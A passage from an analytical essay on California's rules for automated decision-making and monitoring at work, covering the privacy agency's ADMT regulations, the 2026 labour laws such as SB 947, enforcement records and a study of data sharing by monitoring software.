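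Employers have until the end of 2027 to assess processing they began before the rules took effect. By 1 April 2028 they must send the Agency basic information, including how many assessments they carried out for each kind of processing. An executive must certify under penalty of perjury that the information is true. The Agency or the attorney general can demand a full report, which the employer must supply within 30 days.

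### The case for narrower rules

Business groups argued first that the Agency was exceeding its powers. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber 2025) told the Agency that its draft encroached on efforts by the Legislature and the governor to strike a balance on ADMT. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) objected similarly and added that the requirements would harm economic growth and burden small businesses most.

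One commenter in the Agency's public file made the legal argument in more detail, saying that the phrase "automated decisionmaking" comes from European privacy law, where it means decisions based solely on automated processing. If California's voters adopted the phrase with that meaning, the commenter argued, the Agency had no power to regulate software that merely helps a manager decide. The comparison with European law is fair insofar as the coalition had itself cited the European rule as a precedent for an opt-out. But the CPRA also told the Agency to cover profiling, which, as the coalition noted in June, includes predicting how people will perform at work. Such a prediction is not itself a decision, so it is hard to believe that the voters meant only decisions without human involvement.

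Businesses also objected that the rules would cover ordinary tools. Even after the May changes, commenters quoted in the Agency's *FSOR Appendix B* said that the text might apply to hiring platforms and to basic software for analysing employees' performance or deciding who qualified for a routine bonus. The concern was reasonable for the 2023 draft, which covered tools that facilitate decisions, as almost any spreadsheet does. It is much weaker against the final text, which excludes such tools unless they replace human decision-making.

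The Agency said in its Final Statement of Reasons that it revised the rules to focus on the riskiest uses, bring California closer to other jurisdictions and "simplify implementation for businesses at this time", a phrase it used repeatedly to justify deletions. It estimated that the revised package would cost businesses $4.835 billion over ten years, down from $9.725 billion.

That fall in cost is weak evidence that strong ADMT rules would have been expensive. Cybersecurity audits, which have little to do with how employers manage people, make up 71 per cent of the remaining cost, and part of the fall came from correcting an assumption about those audits. The ADMT rules account for $448 million, or 9 per cent. The Agency expected them to cover 5,233 firms, so the average cost is about $86,000 per firm over the decade, or less than $9,000 a year. Wider rules would have covered more firms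 and probably cost each of them more, but the coalition had a fair argument that employers could automate most of the notices.

The Agency estimated the package's benefits at $282 billion over ten years, all from avoided cybercrime. It acknowledged other benefits but did not try to put a dollar value on them. The total therefore leaves out, for example, the benefit to a worker who keeps her job because an appeal exposes a faulty score, and the ADMT rules could appear in these figures only as a cost.

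The 5,233 firms are 10 per cent of the businesses subject to the CCPA, a share the Agency estimated from its own "knowledge and expertise". The coalition concluded that fewer than 10 per cent of workers at businesses subject to the CCPA would have any protection, since not everyone at a covered firm is subject to its ADMT. This does not follow, because if the firms that automate decisions are mostly very large, a tenth of businesses could employ far more than a tenth of the workers.

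### Whether employers decide their own coverage

The coalition had warned since January 2025 that an employer could "self-certify" itself out of the rules. Ellie Spangler developed the argument in a 2026 essay for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. She argues that an employer can avoid the rules by claiming that a person is sufficiently involved, by classifying its software as an excluded tool such as a calculator or spreadsheet, or by saying that its system never produces a distinct significant decision. She writes that "no authority can verify these claims".

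This goes too far as a statement of law. The three conditions for human involvement are a legal test, and an employer that misapplies them breaks the rules even if it believes it has complied. The Agency can investigate, hold a hearing and impose a fine. Employers also make the first judgment about their duties under most other laws. A restaurant, for example, decides whether a dishwasher is an employee entitled to the minimum wage, but paying the minimum wage is still mandatory.

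But Spangler is largely right on the practical point. The suspended picker may not know that a score exists, whereas the dishwasher can read her payslip. An employer that decides it is not using ADMT does not have to record that decision, report it or tell its workers. If the employer is wrong, someone outside the company has to suspect it before the Agency can act. Workers cannot sue, and the Agency deleted a proposed requirement that businesses tell people they could complain to the Agency when refusing certain data requests.

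New York City's experience supports her. Local Law 144, the city's law on bias audits for hiring software, lets employers decide whether their tools qualify. The Roosevelt Institute essay cites a 2025 audit in which the state comptroller found that officials' inability to identify employers who were breaking the law was a basic obstacle to enforcement.

The spreadsheet route adds little to the first, because an employer would still have to show that a person was properly involved. As an example of ADMT use, the Agency's March 2024 draft described a business that used spreadsheet formulas to choose which employees to fire. The Agency later cut the example, but it kept the condition that an excluded tool must not replace human decision-making, and it explained that businesses could not use such tools to avoid the rules.

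Spangler's third point is stronger. Much workplace software scores a worker every few minutes, and the scores gradually affect which shifts and tasks she receives, without the software ever making a decision she could identify. Spangler cites an OECD survey in which 90 per cent of American managers reported using algorithmic tools to monitor, evaluate or instruct workers. The figure is not directly comparable with the Agency's 10 per cent estimate, which counts businesses rather than managers, but such a wide gap suggests most of these tools will fall outside the ADMT rules.

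She is wrong, though, to call such systems "unregulated". If they rely on systematic observation of workers, the employer will often have to conduct a risk assessment, and from April 2028 the Agency will receive a count of these assessments by type. A warehouse operator that reports several for observing its pickers and none for ADMT would be an obvious company to investigate. But the Agency would have to choose to investigate, and it would be more than a year too late for a picker suspended in January 2027.

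## From privacy rights to employment law, 2025–2026

In a November 2025 article, Bernhardt and Mishal Khan, a senior researcher in her programme, called the Agency's final rules "significantly weakened" and blamed opposition from the technology sector. They are right that the rules became weaker, since the definition of ADMT had narrowed with each draft. Their explanation leaves out the governor and the California Chamber of Commerce, which represents employers of every kind.

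The article is mostly about state legislatures, where unions were having more success. By then, Bernhardt's programme was tracking more than 350 bills and laws on technology at work. Unions in California, Massachusetts and several other states had proposed broad bills that covered firms of every size and contractors as well as employees. Many of these bills required a person to make the final decision about a worker and gave workers a right to appeal. California's version, SB 7 (the No Robo Bosses Act), was one of the first to reach a governor.

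Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025. According to HR Dive, he shared the concern about unregulated automated decisions but objected that the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He also said that its restrictions were too broad and that it did not directly address misuse. His objection to the notices is partly justified, since telling a worker that her employer uses scheduling software does not make her safer. But his claim about misuse is less convincing, because the bill's main target was firing by software.

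Khan and Bernhardt described legal standards as a "bedrock" but did not expect legislation to be enough. They wrote that workers should take part in deciding which technologies companies develop, how employers use them and who shares in the gains. That would require public investment in technology that helps workers, regulation of AI developers and much stronger rights to organise and bargain.

### The 2026 laws

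On 30 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed four laws on workplace technology and announced them in *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). All four are in the Labor Code, where Bernhardt had wanted such rules since 2021.

SB 947, the successor to SB 7, matters most for workers' data. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), from 1 July 2027 an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire an employee. If the employer relies primarily on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision. If that person cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employer must give written notice with the decision, and the employee can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data that the system used.

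SB 947 would help the warehouse picker whose supervisor suspended her mainly because of a productivity score of 41. The Agency's ADMT rules do not cover her case, but under SB 947 her employer would probably count as having relied primarily on the score and would have to tell her so. The bill probably also covers written warnings, which the ADMT rules leave out.

Corroboration is a weaker safeguard than it sounds because the reviewer may rely on the same data that produced the output. The reviewer could therefore corroborate the picker's score with the scanner log used to calculate it, which recorded forty idle minutes, even though the scanner was broken. AB 1651, the failed 2022 bill, would have required independent evidence. SB 947 does not require the reviewer to ask the picker for her account, and it does not clearly protect a reviewer whose managers resent him for rejecting the score.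 Khan and Bernhardt had singled out bills that let workers override software without fear of discipline.

Employers also have some room to argue that the law does not apply. Its definition of an automated system includes software that assists a decision, as the coalition had wanted the Agency's definition to do. But the duties to corroborate and notify apply only when an employer relies "primarily" on the software. The law does not define "primarily", so an employer could say that the supervisor's own opinion counted for more. If the state brings a case and shows that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. This partly answers Spangler's objection that employers decide for themselves whether they are covered, but only once a case has begun.

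Legislators narrowed the bill considerably before passing it. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that it would once have given workers a copy of the last twelve months of data behind a decision and let them sue. It also covered "deactivation", platform companies' term for removing a driver or courier from an app. The final law offers a description instead of a copy and covers only employees, which excludes job applicants and ride-hailing drivers who are independent contractors.

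An employee of a large company can already request a copy of her data under the CCPA, so the description mainly tells her which data counted against her. It is a new right for employees of small firms and public bodies, which the CCPA does not cover. The University of California, Bernhardt's employer, is covered only if its regents agree, so it may remain outside this law as well as the CCPA.

The other three laws are narrower. AB 1883 bans AI surveillance tools that infer employees' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026). An analysis by the California Assembly shows that the April version would also have banned inferences from a worker's gait and inferences about whether a worker was engaging in legally protected activity. Under the final text, the ban does not stop employers from using surveillance tools "to ensure safety".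 The law would probably not have helped the Seattle truck drivers whose cab cameras tracked their eye movements, because eye tracking need not involve emotions and the company could have called it a safety measure.

AB 1331 bans monitoring in workplace bathrooms. In 2025 the bill also covered other employee-only areas and barred employers from recording how often workers used them, according to the California Senate's *AB 1331*. The signed text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026), lets employers check when a worker enters and leaves. A warehouse can therefore still time a picker's bathroom breaks, and she may mind this most, since she can usually leave her scanner outside.

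California already requires employers to give advance notice of certain mass layoffs, relocations and closures. Under SB 951, these notices must include information about AI if AI or other automation wholly or substantially caused the job losses, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which sponsored the bill, says the law also directs the state to study how AI affects hiring.

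| Law | 2021 demands it partly meets | New right to see or correct data |
|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | Limits on algorithms, disclosure, protection from discrimination and retaliation | A description of the data after discipline or dismissal; no correction |
| AB 1883 | Limits on electronic monitoring | None |
| AB 1331 | Limits on electronic monitoring | None |
| SB 951 | Disclosure | None |

None of the laws bans selling workers' data or limits employers to collecting what they need. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce SB 947, AB 1883 and AB 1331, with penalties of up to $500 per violation. Legislators removed employees' own right to sue from AB 1883 as well, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. Employees might still be able to seek penalties under the Private Attorneys General Act, since none of the three texts rules this out. That older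 state law lets employees sue on California's behalf over many Labor Code violations.

The Chamber opposed SB 947 and SB 951 because of compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua. The California Farm Bureau complained in *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) that SB 947 regulated "low-risk applications" of automated systems. That objection fits SB 7 better. Firing a worker is not a low-risk use of software, and SB 947 requires notice only after an employer has relied mainly on software to discipline or fire someone.

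Bernhardt told Merchant that the laws were "a breakthrough moment in tech policy" but that much remained to be done. She also said that employers' use of monitoring and algorithmic management had "literally no rules of the road". This was an exaggeration in California, where the CCPA and the warehouse quota law already applied. Merchant reports that Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required public employers to give unions 45 days' notice before buying or introducing AI that affected their members. That bill would have done more than any of the four he signed for the bargaining power that Bernhardt and Khan had called for.

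### The CCPA in practice

Regulators have taken some interest in workers' rights under the CCPA. In July 2023 Attorney General Rob Bonta announced that he had written to large California employers to ask how they were complying with the law for employees and job applicants. In September 2025 the Agency fined Tractor Supply, a chain of rural supply stores, $1.35 million, partly because it had not told job applicants about their privacy rights. The case began with a consumer's complaint, and much of it concerned customers. A missing notice is also one of the easier violations to prove, because an investigator only has to read what the company published. Finding out whether an employer gave a worker her complete file is much harder.

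Published figures do not show how often workers ask for their data or how often employers refuse. The CCPA regulations require only businesses that handle the data of at least 10 million consumers to count requests each year, and those businesses need not count workers' requests separately. In Europe, few workers compared with consumers have used their rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, according to *Data Laws at Work*. California's workers may behave differently, but they have had less time to learn about their rights and cannot sue over a refused request.

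Employment law has produced at least one larger penalty. In 2024 the Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for more than 59,000 violations of the warehouse quota law at two sites, according to *Protecting Workers in the Age of AI* (2026), a brief from IELCC, a labour research centre at UC Riverside. This supports Bernhardt's preference for agencies that already police workplaces. But the violations were failures to give workers written notice of their quotas, so even this case was about disclosure, not directly the pace of work.

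### What monitoring software passes on

A worker can request her data only from a company she knows has it. The 2026 study of workplace monitoring software found that many companies she has never dealt with may hold some of it.

Researchers at Northeastern University and their colleagues tested nine services, including Hubstaff, Time Doctor 2 and When I Work. They signed up as an employer, set up the software for workers and logged in as an employee, recording what the websites and apps sent to other companies. All nine shared identifying details. The recipients in the 121 recorded cases included Google, Microsoft and AppLovin, a mobile advertising company. The services also sent information about online activity, such as internet addresses and pages visited, to 145 outside domains. Three could track a worker's precise location at any time, even with the app in the background and possibly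 after she had clocked out.

The researchers observed these transfers directly instead of relying on privacy policies, which is strong evidence that the transfers happen. Their results do not show what the recipients did with the data. They also do not measure how many workers were affected, because the researchers counted types of transfer from test accounts. According to the university's announcement, the data went to "hundreds" of data brokers and technology companies, but the 145 domains include Stripe, a payment processor, and one company can own several domains. Sending names and email addresses to advertising companies is harder to explain as a normal part of running a time clock.

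An employer may not know about these transfers either, so it could answer a worker's access request honestly and still leave them out. The researchers recommend banning the sale or sharing of worker data, ending unlimited retention and barring the collection of sensitive information. Bernhardt and colleagues proposed much the same limits on collection and sale in 2021. Regulators would need to run tests like these to enforce such limits.

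### Individual rights and collective power

*Data Laws at Work* is about EU law, but its criticism applies to California because the CPRA was modelled on the GDPR. It argues against relying on transparency and consent, partly because workers are subordinate to their employers and partly because automated systems often judge workers against one another. A picker might fetch 100 items an hour on both Monday and Tuesday but score lower on Tuesday because her colleagues were faster. Her own file could be complete and correct and still not explain the change.

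The essay's main evidence comes from drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. With help from a drivers' union and the nonprofit Worker Info Exchange, they spent years in court and won access to information about their pay and dismissals, but could not use it to reduce the harm in any systematic way. The essay concludes that the law should restrict harmful practices rather than merely expose them. One group of cases cannot prove that access never helps, and platform drivers are easier to replace than many employees. But these drivers had more legal power than Californians do, since they could sue a company for withholding their data.

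Bernhardt already accepts most of this. She rejects consent as a basis for workplace rules, wants direct limits on employers, and regards transparency as a first step. Her view of what workers can do with information is more hopeful than the essay's, but her 2021 proposals did not depend on that view alone.

*Data Rights for Workers*, another legal article, also questions Bernhardt's reliance on employment law. It argues that extending consumer privacy laws to workers would do little to protect them, and that traditional labour law fails too because it leaves firms largely free to collect and exploit data. It concludes that workers need collective rights over data and a say in how employers use technology. This is a fair criticism of SB 947, which regulates some decisions but not data collection. It applies less to her plan, which would limit collection through employment law and give workers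 the right to bargain over technology.

Access rights might be more useful if workers exercised them together. In her essay for the Roosevelt Institute, Spangler imagines 10,000 workers requesting information about how software evaluates them, which their union then uses in negotiations. In the warehouse, one picker's file shows forty idle minutes, but a few hundred files might show that the idle periods cluster around one model of scanner, or that scores fall whenever managers add faster temporary staff. The union could then ask for a contract that bars discipline based on those scores. Pooling the files would address the problem of relative scores, which no worker can detect from her own file.

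Spangler gives no example of a union that has done this. The Uber and Ola drivers came close, but their data did not lead to lasting change, even with a union's support. A union with a contract to negotiate would have more leverage, but it may need the requests less, because federal labour law already lets it demand information relevant to bargaining. Pooled requests could matter most where workers are still trying to form a union. But somebody would have to persuade workers with insecure jobs to ask for their files one by one, and the employer would have no contract to negotiate.

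There is better evidence that unions can bargain over technology. The UC Berkeley Labor Center has documented more than 175 union agreements on the subject, according to IELCC. *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026), published by the Washington research organisation Equitable Growth, is a survey of unionised workers' experience of such terms. A survey can show whether contract terms make a difference to the workers they cover, but it cannot establish that access requests helped to win those terms. This one also leaves out workers without a union, who include most of the low-wage workers in Bernhardt's research.

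SB 947 may give unions something more to bargain with. An employer and a union can agree to waive the law, but only in a contract that sets pay and working conditions and "provides protection from algorithmic management". An employer that dislikes the corroboration rule has a reason to offer something in return for a waiver. A strong union could demand a ban on discipline based on scan rates, but because the law sets no minimum level of protection, a weak one might agree to a waiver for a small pay rise and a vague promise.
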